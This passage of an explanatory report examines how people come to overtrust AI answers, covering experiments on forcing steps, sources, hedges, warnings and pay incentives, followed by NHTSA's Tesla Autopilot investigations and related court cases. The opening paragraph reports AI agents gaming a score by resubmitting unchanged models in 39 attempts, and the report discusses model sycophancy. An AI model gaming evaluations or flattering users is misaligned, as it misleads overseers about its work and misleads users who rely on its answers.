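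The improvement was far from complete. Two of the sycophancy runs closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The fixes probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the check on general ability was too loose to reject a drop of that size. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these attempts.

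Small open models are easier to experiment on than commercial ones. In a separate trial, though, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about handing such work to AI. They warn that when research is hard to supervise, its results may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen's team accepts that its findings may not extend to such research. Testers can easily check whether a model gives in to a user about a fact, because they have the right answer. It is much harder to tell whether a long conversation about someone's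 marriage has left them too confident in the model's advice.

Sycophancy looks like a technical fault that engineers can reduce but not yet eliminate. The case that developers neglect it rests on what they measure before releasing a model. Sharma's team had published its sycophancy tests 18 months before the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Adding a test to the review would have cost little compared with training the model, but OpenAI did so only after the rollback. The slow change in benchmarks is harder to blame on any one company, because a developer that teaches its model to abstain looks worse than competitors that don't.

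### What the tests leave out about users

All of these tests examine what a model writes, not whether anyone believes it. The users in Bhattacharjee's test are synthetic characters who each send one prewritten message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the test measures how sensitive models are to such messages and can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues likewise call their benchmarks proxies for what happens once people use a model.

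A real user might ignore a well-placed "I'm not sure", or keep rephrasing the question until the model gives a definite answer. Users also differ in how much they know. A pharmacist may notice an odd dosage that a worried parent would accept, but the model's answer is the same in both cases, so it gets the same score.

A more reliable model can even increase overreliance. Suppose a developer improves the assistant in the earlier example so that 95 of its 100 answers are right. The user is impressed, stops checking, and accepts all five wrong answers. Overreliance rises from 75% to 100%, although the number of accepted errors falls from 15 to five. The user is better off by that count, but may be worse off overall if one of the five is a drug dose that they would once have looked up. No test of the model alone would detect that harm.

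## Does reducing overtrust work, and can it do harm?

Only experiments with people can show whether a warning or a new interface reduces overreliance. The experiments so far partly support the most charitable explanation for the neglect, that reducing overtrust is hard and sometimes unwise. Most of the methods tested changed how often people accepted an AI's answers, but far fewer made people more accurate.

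### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran one of the first experiments on cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested swaps, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

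When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time. Forcing cut this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI still did much better, finding the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

Over the whole task, forcing made no measurable difference. People chose the best swap 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it, and found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the published averages suggest that when the AI was right, people's success at finding the right ingredient fell from roughly 72% without forcing to 67% with it. This cancelled most of the gain from cases where the AI was wrong.

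Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mainly a correlation between liking and trusting a design less and doing better when the AI was wrong. But when people rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, which isn't a statistically significant difference. People did find the forcing designs more complex. The study used a 15-minute paid task, so it can't show whether customers would leave a product because of these designs.

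The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, forcing raised the share of best swaps after a wrong suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

Steps that force users to think before relying on an AI may not have to be laborious. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Of the forcing steps they compared, one focused on assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. A 30-second wait, by contrast, delays people even if they don't use the time to think.

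### Explanations and sources

A gentler approach is to give people information to help them judge the AI's answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

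The middle columns of the table give the results. The last two columns, calculated from those results, show how often people would end up with the right answer if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People right, if Theta is right 50% of the time | People right, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
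|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. When Theta was right half the time, sources alone worked best. If it were right 90% of the time, sources alone would do worse than an explanation alone, because there would be few wrong answers to catch and many right ones that people might reject. People would probably behave differently with a better chatbot, so the last column is only a rough guide. But many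 of these experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than a product people would pay for, so the design that works best in an experiment may not be the best one for a product.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some of those who did click found that the source contradicted Theta, and 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer in such cases. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but sources that a chatbot has made up could easily have the opposite effect.

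People also missed obvious errors. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

Several chatbots and AI search engines already provide sources, so developers have not ignored this remedy. Sources made Kim's participants more confident and led them to rate the answers as better justified. A company could therefore add sources to please users and reduce overreliance as a side effect, but forcing has no such commercial advantage.

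### Expressions of doubt

How sure an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Hedging can therefore reduce overtrust, but only if the hedges appear on answers that are likely to be wrong.

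Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on AI more appropriately and others didn't. In one of them, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a search assistant that was wrong half the time. Starting some answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" cut agreement with the assistant from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like" had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the assistant, nearly all of whom searched the web themselves, got 74% right, so the first-person phrase only raised accuracy to about the level people reached without the assistant. It also made people less willing to use the assistant in future.

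Admitting uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes an experiment in which 64 civilians and 65 soldiers watched videos of two house searches, each with a drone that scouted ahead. One drone gave plain advice, and the other added how certain it was, such as "with 70% certainty". Both drones then missed a danger, either a thief or a smoking bomb. Civilians gave the drone that stated its certainty an average trust score of 3.62 out of 6 and the other 3.36. The soldiers' scores were 3.54 and 3.35.

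This should reassure a company that fears honesty will drive users away, but it is weak evidence that honesty reduces overtrust. The civilians trusted the two drones about equally until the mistake, then lost less trust in the drone that had stated its certainty. They watched videos and made no decisions, so nobody knows whether they would have followed its advice more carefully.

### Warnings, general and particular

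A general warning seems to achieve very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in the journal *Medical Education* that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, found a similar result in a study of just 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each of 144 steps, their software estimated the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. If estimated trust exceeded estimated trustworthiness by more than a small margin, the software displayed a message to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. On the 26 overtrust steps where this message was the software's only response, the person's estimated trust stayed the same 21 times.

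Warning people about a choice as they make it can do much more. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or inspect a picture themselves. They knew that people judged the pictures correctly about 75% of the time. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, when its reliability dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop.

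People who had only the indicator inspected 15% of the pictures themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Other groups got an extra cue if they kept choosing the drone after it had become unreliable. When the cue was the message "This choice might not be a good idea", the share of pictures they inspected themselves rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes were less effective. People given those cues inspected 37% to 42% of the pictures themselves.

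During the storm, the group with the written message was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group without cues. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a related measure of how well people told potholes from clear road improved significantly. The results cover 116 people, because another 78 steered off course and ran out of time.

The message could appear at the right moment because the software had information on when the drone had become unreliable. A chatbot's developer often doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Much of the difficulty in reducing overtrust is therefore technical, because people will respond to a well-timed warning, but developers have to work out when to give it.

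An apparent success in Ding's study is easy to misread. A hidden researcher planted flaws in the chatbot's answers and sometimes had the chatbot correct them. The corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of overtrust, while adding an explanation narrowed it in only one of four. But the researchers counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raised its trustworthiness score, and in three of the six cases the person's trust rose too. The gap narrowed because this score rose, so nobody had to become warier. Fixing a fault is a good way to reduce overtrust, but only when the developer already knows about the fault.

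### Paying people to disagree

People may also accept a wrong answer because finding a better one isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Let *P*(AI) be the chance that the AI is right, *P*(H) the chance that the person would be right working alone, and *e* the cost of the effort. If *g* is the reward for a right answer and *b* the penalty for a wrong one, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

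*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *e*/(*g* + *b*).

Suppose a worker would be right 80% of the time on her own, would pay a penny to avoid the effort, and ends up five pence better off with a right answer than with a wrong one. Then *e*/(*g* + *b*) is 1/5, or 20 percentage points, so it makes sense for her to accept answers from an AI that is right only 60% of the time. If the difference were £5, the AI would have to be right at least 79.8% of the time. So people who know exactly how accurate an AI is, and therefore don't overtrust it, can still overrely on it.

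Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, and showed an AI's suggestion and its confidence for each. One group earned six pence for each right answer. A second group earned three pence for each right answer, plus three more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third group also earned three pence for each right answer, but the bonus for solving an image themselves was six pence and applied only where the AI had low confidence.

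| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed (average) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

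The bonuses cut acceptance of the AI's answers by more than half but changed overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, partly because people gamed the system. Several admitted to "solving" images when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven points where people usually beat the AI, but it took more mental effort and people completed fewer images.

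Holstein and colleagues also warn of underreliance. On images where the AI is usually more accurate than people, the targeted bonus cut acceptance from 73% to 52%. But accuracy on those images rose from 81% to 87%, so many people must have examined the images themselves and reached the same answer as the AI. The drop in acceptance therefore overstates the harm.

### What a warning costs

The earlier example of 100 answers shows how accuracy can barely change even when acceptance changes a lot. That example counted every rejection of a wrong answer as a success, but a user who rejects a wrong answer still needs a correct answer.

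Suppose the user finds the right answer half the time after rejecting the assistant's. Before the warning, the user accepts 76 right answers and rejects nine answers in all, so they end up with 76 + 4.5 = 80.5 right. After the warning, they accept 68 right answers and six wrong ones and reject the other 26, so they end up with 68 + 13 = 81 right. Overreliance falls from 75% to 30%, but the user has to work out 17 more questions to get 0.5 more right answers.

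The result depends heavily on how good the user is without the assistant:

| User's success after rejecting an answer | Right answers before the warning | Right answers after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.25 | 74.5 |
| 50% | 80.5 | 81 |
| 75% | 82.75 | 87.5 |

The warning improves accuracy only if the user succeeds more than 47% of the time after rejecting an answer. The same warning could therefore help a pharmacist but harm a worried parent, even though the parent more obviously needs protection.

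Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone who has rejected an answer knows that the matter is unsettled and may ask a colleague or put off the decision, while someone who has accepted a wrong answer has no reason to do either. If an accepted error does three times as much harm as a mistake made after a rejection, the warning reduces the total harm from 15 × 3 + 4.5 = 49.5 to 6 × 3 + 13 = 31. It is then clearly worthwhile, even though the number of mistakes falls only from 19.5 to 19.

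This is a reasonable reason for a developer to hold back a blunt warning, but a much weaker one for not testing the use of sources or well-timed messages, which did better in the experiments.

### Is undertrust the bigger problem?

Some people refuse good advice from machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and say people may ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether because they overrate their own abilities, have seen the system fail or were already uncomfortable with automation. A pharmacist who has ignored a program's alerts since seeing it miss a dangerous drug combination doesn't need a reminder that the program makes mistakes.

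It isn't clear whether people usually start out too wary or too trusting. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) says that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they see it make an error, and then lose trust quickly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a framework in which people instead begin with algorithm aversion, learn to use the system sensibly and end up dependent on it. Warnings belong at the start if the first account is right. If the second is right, early warnings would add to people's aversion, and warnings should come months later, when people have stopped checking.

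Polls about AI in general, like the survey of consumers' trust in companies, don't measure whether people believe the answer on the screen. People also commonly cite these polls to argue that undertrust matters more, reasoning that if the public is already wary of AI, we shouldn't make it warier. Cheng's participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply swayed them just as much. Polls also include people who never use a chatbot and so won't see a warning inside one.

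Someone who is generally wary of AI can still trust it too little on one task and too much on another. A teacher might refuse to let an AI draft a routine letter, which it would do well, but accept its account of a medical study, which it gets wrong. Telling her to trust AI more would help with the letter but make the second mistake more likely.

Another objection is that reducing overtrust can be paternalistic. An adult who wants a quick suggestion for dinner may be happy with one bad answer in 20, and making them write down their own idea first overrides a reasonable choice. This objection is strongest when users know how often the AI is wrong and bear the loss themselves. It is weaker for the user who thought the assistant had succeeded 91 times when it had succeeded 80 times, and weaker still for a doctor whose patient would suffer from the error. It also applies more to a compulsory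 wait, which people can't skip, than to a source or a hedge, which they can ignore.

Even professionals can do much worse when they rely on AI for the wrong task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes Dell'Acqua and colleagues' randomised trial of 758 management consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, using it lowered the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points. Showing that undertrust matters more than overtrust would require comparing losses like this with the value of the help that similar people refuse.

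### When is an answer worth checking?

Nobody should check everything. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes a few minutes of the user's time, worth $2, and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time and a wrong answer could lose the user $20, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80 on average, which is less than the user's time is worth.

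| AI's accuracy | Loss from an uncaught error | Average saving from a check | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $20 | $0.80 | No |
| 95% | $5,000 | $200 | Yes |
| 99% | $20 | $0.16 | No |
| 99% | $5,000 | $40 | Yes |

When an AI is 95% accurate, it makes sense to check any answer where a mistake could cost more than $50. At 99% accuracy, the threshold rises to $250. A user who stops checking answers where a mistake could cost $100 after the AI improves is therefore being sensible, and a warning that pushes them to keep checking would waste their time.

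The rule also helps explain why some methods work better than others. A good source makes checking easier and more likely to catch an error. A compulsory wait delays every answer, including those not worth checking. A well-placed hedge shows the user which answers have a high chance of error. Suppose the AI that is right 95% of the time flags a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. With $20 at stake, checking a flagged answer saves $4.80 on average, and checking an unflagged one saves about $0.36. Only the flagged answers are then worth checking, whereas without the flags it wouldn't be worth checking any.

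A user who follows the rule will still check too little if someone else bears the loss. If checking takes a clerk's time and she loses nothing when an applicant gets the wrong decision, she has no selfish reason to check.

### Do better models solve the problem?

Overtrust might largely disappear as models improve. An AI that goes from 95% to 99% accuracy makes a fifth as many errors. If people's trust stays the same while the system gets better, overtrust shrinks even if nobody warns them. People's attempts to correct the AI may also do more harm than good. Someone who is right half the time on their own gains nothing by rejecting answers that are right 99% of the time, unless they can tell which ones are wrong.

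Even the loss of skills may matter less as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic to calculators is less worrying, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that LLMs are different because they aren't yet reliable across the many skills they could erode, and because people need skills such as critical thinking to judge information at all. Better models weaken the first reason but not the second.

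The opposite view is that rarer errors are harder to catch. People who see 99 good answers in a row have little reason to examine the next one, and the remaining errors may be subtle. If the chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 20%, checking an answer from an AI that is 99% accurate is worth more than $2 only when more than $1,000 is at stake. People who follow the checking rule would then let many costly errors through.

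No experiment described here tests this directly over months of use with a very reliable AI. The closest is Okamura and Yamada's, in which people who had only an indicator kept relying on the drone after its reliability fell to 50%. They missed a drop far more obvious than one wrong answer in 100, after seeing the drone work well at only a handful of checkpoints. In the safari experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, people likewise checked the cat-feeding robot less as it worked well day after day.

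People's trust in an AI may also rise faster than its ability. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, asked 300 people whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. People couldn't judge its answers about obscure animals such as the markhor, so they relied on how well it identified cats and dogs. That is a good guide only if the AI is about equally good at both. An update that improves a chatbot's everyday answers could therefore lead people to trust it more on specialist questions where it hasn't improved.

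Pareek and colleagues also temporarily lowered the AI's accuracy. Before restoring it, they told some participants that the AI's underlying model had been updated. These participants ended up trusting the AI more than they had at first, while participants who saw an equally accurate AI without this message regained only part of their trust. Developers often announce new models, and if this result carries over to real products, each announcement could raise trust more than the improvement justifies.

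People can also get more wrong answers from a more accurate AI if they use it much more. Someone who asks 100 questions of an AI that is right 95% of the time gets five wrong answers. If greater accuracy leads them to ask 1,000 questions of an AI that is right 99% of the time, they get ten. They also get many more right answers, so they may well be better off, but they have twice as many errors to catch.

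We can compare the two views by multiplying the chance of an error by the chance that the user misses it. At 95% accuracy, a user who catches 80% of errors accepts one wrong answer per 100 answers (0.05 × 0.2). If that user switches to a model with 99% accuracy and stops checking, they still accept one per 100, so the better model makes them no safer. But the user in the earlier example caught only a quarter of the errors. At 95% accuracy, that user would accept 3.75 wrong answers per 100, so the better model would make them safer even if they stopped checking.

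The experiments suggest that most people are closer to the second user. Kim's participants accepted between 68% and 83% of Theta's wrong answers, although the questions were unusually hard. Ordinary users catch few errors now, so better models should reduce the harm from each answer. The danger is greater in places such as pharmacies, where people check carefully and catch most errors, because a more reliable AI could lead them to check less carefully.

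## Have other industries treated overtrust as a safety defect?

For about a decade, carmakers have faced the problem of drivers trusting driver-assistance systems too much. A system steers well for thousands of miles, the driver gradually stops watching the road, and the system then encounters something it can't handle. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has closed two investigations of this pattern in Tesla's Autopilot. It found no defect in the first, which closed in 2017, but closed the second in 2024 after concluding that there had been a defect and that Tesla's way of keeping drivers attentive was too weak for what the system let them do.

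### From reckless drivers to foreseeable misuse

The American car industry once explained crashes as isolated cases of reckless driving, which made them the responsibility of drivers, traffic police and road builders. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* challenged this view by arguing that carmakers shared the responsibility.

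Engineers who study accidents in complex systems now usually assume that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgement they could with the information they had. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. So when these engineers learn that a driver wasn't watching the road, they still ask why, and whether another design would have prevented it. They prefer to remove a hazard altogether, but if they can't, they add controls that return the system to a safe state.

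People who don't use a machine can also be overconfident in it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted the early incidents.

The same paper accuses the AI industry of "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and end users, and of confusing safety with better performance. The second charge is too sweeping, because a model that makes fewer errors does protect people who don't check its answers.

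American law on car defects took up foreseeable misuse in 1975, in a court case about some General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels were breaking. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. NHTSA still cites the decision, known as "Wheels", for the principle that an unreasonable risk can be a safety defect even if it comes from owners' abuse of the product, as long as the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. In 2016 the agency applied similar reasoning to automated safety technology. It said that drivers should read the manual but don't always, so manufacturers have to design for inattentive drivers.

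Under this principle, a known human tendency counts as a defect only if the risk is also unreasonable. The two Autopilot investigations differ mainly on whether the risk was unreasonable.

### The Florida crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds. The driver didn't brake or steer, and the automatic emergency brakes, which weren't designed for crossing traffic, didn't activate.

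NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report from its Office of Defects Investigation, shows that Tesla had foreseen this kind of behaviour. The agency had ordered the company to disclose which types of misuse it considered during development, and Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated.

Autopilot's main safeguard was a sensor that detected whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a while, the car displayed a warning. The car sounded a chime 15 seconds after the warning, sounded a more pronounced one at 25 seconds, and began to slow down at 30. At 74 miles per hour, the speed the driver in Florida had set, a car travels about 0.6 miles in 30 seconds. In September 2016 Tesla changed the timing and began to switch Autopilot off for the rest of the journey if a driver didn't respond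 adequately.

NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". Even so, it judged that Tesla had dealt with any unreasonable risk and closed the case, though it added that this wasn't a finding that no defect existed. It treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of the investigation.

The report also found that crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. But this figure compares all miles driven before installation with all miles driven afterwards, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had been driven before they got the software. It is therefore weak evidence of whether drivers were safer when using Autopilot.

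### Hands on the wheel

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after eleven Teslas using Autopilot had crashed at scenes where emergency crews were responding to earlier incidents. It extended the inquiry ten months later, and its *ODI Resume* (2022) explains why, drawing on 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles.

In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car detected hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds beforehand. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during the final stretch on Autopilot.

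So most of these drivers had apparently done what the car checked for. The sensor could detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver was looking at the road, so someone steering with one hand while reading a text message would have passed. NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the system's design makes the behaviour foreseeable.

The agency reviewed 956 crashes in total. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

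NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) has more detail on the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

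In a set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other makers and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver turned the wheel slightly, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved. Other makers generally used more modest names, with words such as "assist". The agency now thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to overestimate the system and "invite drivers to overly trust the automation".

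NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The gap had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In AI terms, NHTSA found that the product's design had encouraged overtrust.

The misuse was just as foreseeable in 2017. But by 2024, the agency had evidence from several hundred crashes that Tesla's safeguards didn't keep drivers attentive, and evidence from competitors' cars that other designs were possible.

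NHTSA based its finding about Autopilot on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided or made less severe. It couldn't show whether Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars, because it lacked data on most crashes. Tesla mostly received data automatically from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag going off. A system could therefore have this kind of defect even if it prevents more crashes than it causes. This matters for AI because developers can often fairly reply that their product does more good than harm.

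### Did the recall work?

Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. But it said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Tesla sent the changes to the cars as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

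NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also turned off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was more likely to realise that Autopilot was off.
- The car checked attention more strictly when it approached traffic controls away from highways.
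- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot started.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, including crashes of all three types. When its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the new inquiry also notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. This was the one-pull setting, which testers found they could change while driving.

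The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than they may seem. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types over roughly a year up to the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes happened in the four and a half months after the recall began, or between four and five a month, so someone could just as easily claim that the recall had cut crashes by three-quarters. Neither conclusion is safe, because the count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and the figures don't account for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

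In the letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, including weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. With those and a full count of crashes, NHTSA could compare crash rates, but it doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. According to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the update by the end of 2025. That is a high completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

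NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which still requires a driver to supervise it. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that in spring 2026 the agency escalated an inquiry into crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. That inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. A second inquiry covers 58 incidents in which cars using the system reportedly broke traffic laws.

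Condon's main example shows the risk of blaming the software too quickly. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The public has less information about other cases. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal filings in November 2026, but the published records are redacted.

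### One crash, two responsible parties

A Miami jury considered similar questions about a single crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries (Insurance Journal, 2026).

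In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. This is a serious objection to the $200 million in punitive damages but a weaker one to the finding that Tesla was 33% responsible, since a driver can be careless in ways the carmaker should have planned for.

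The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised a broader objection in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), urging the appeals court to reject any duty to add features that aren't yet standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a company could defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors' safeguards are equally weak. That defense wouldn't have helped Tesla much, since it was the outlier in NHTSA's comparison, but it could help chatbot companies, most of which rely on much the same disclaimer. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

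In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state unless it changed its marketing. An administrative judge had found the company's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla had already renamed the second system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in February 2026 it avoided the suspension. A more accurate name is inexpensive and hard to object to, but there is little public evidence on whether it makes drivers watch the road more closely.

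### Scoring help and attention together

An investigation like NHTSA's begins after people have died, but regulators elsewhere have made some of the same ideas conditions for selling a car. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It applies in the European Union, among other places, but not in the United States. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged, including where they are looking, and to give increasingly urgent warnings if they are not. It also bars the maker from overstating what the system can do.

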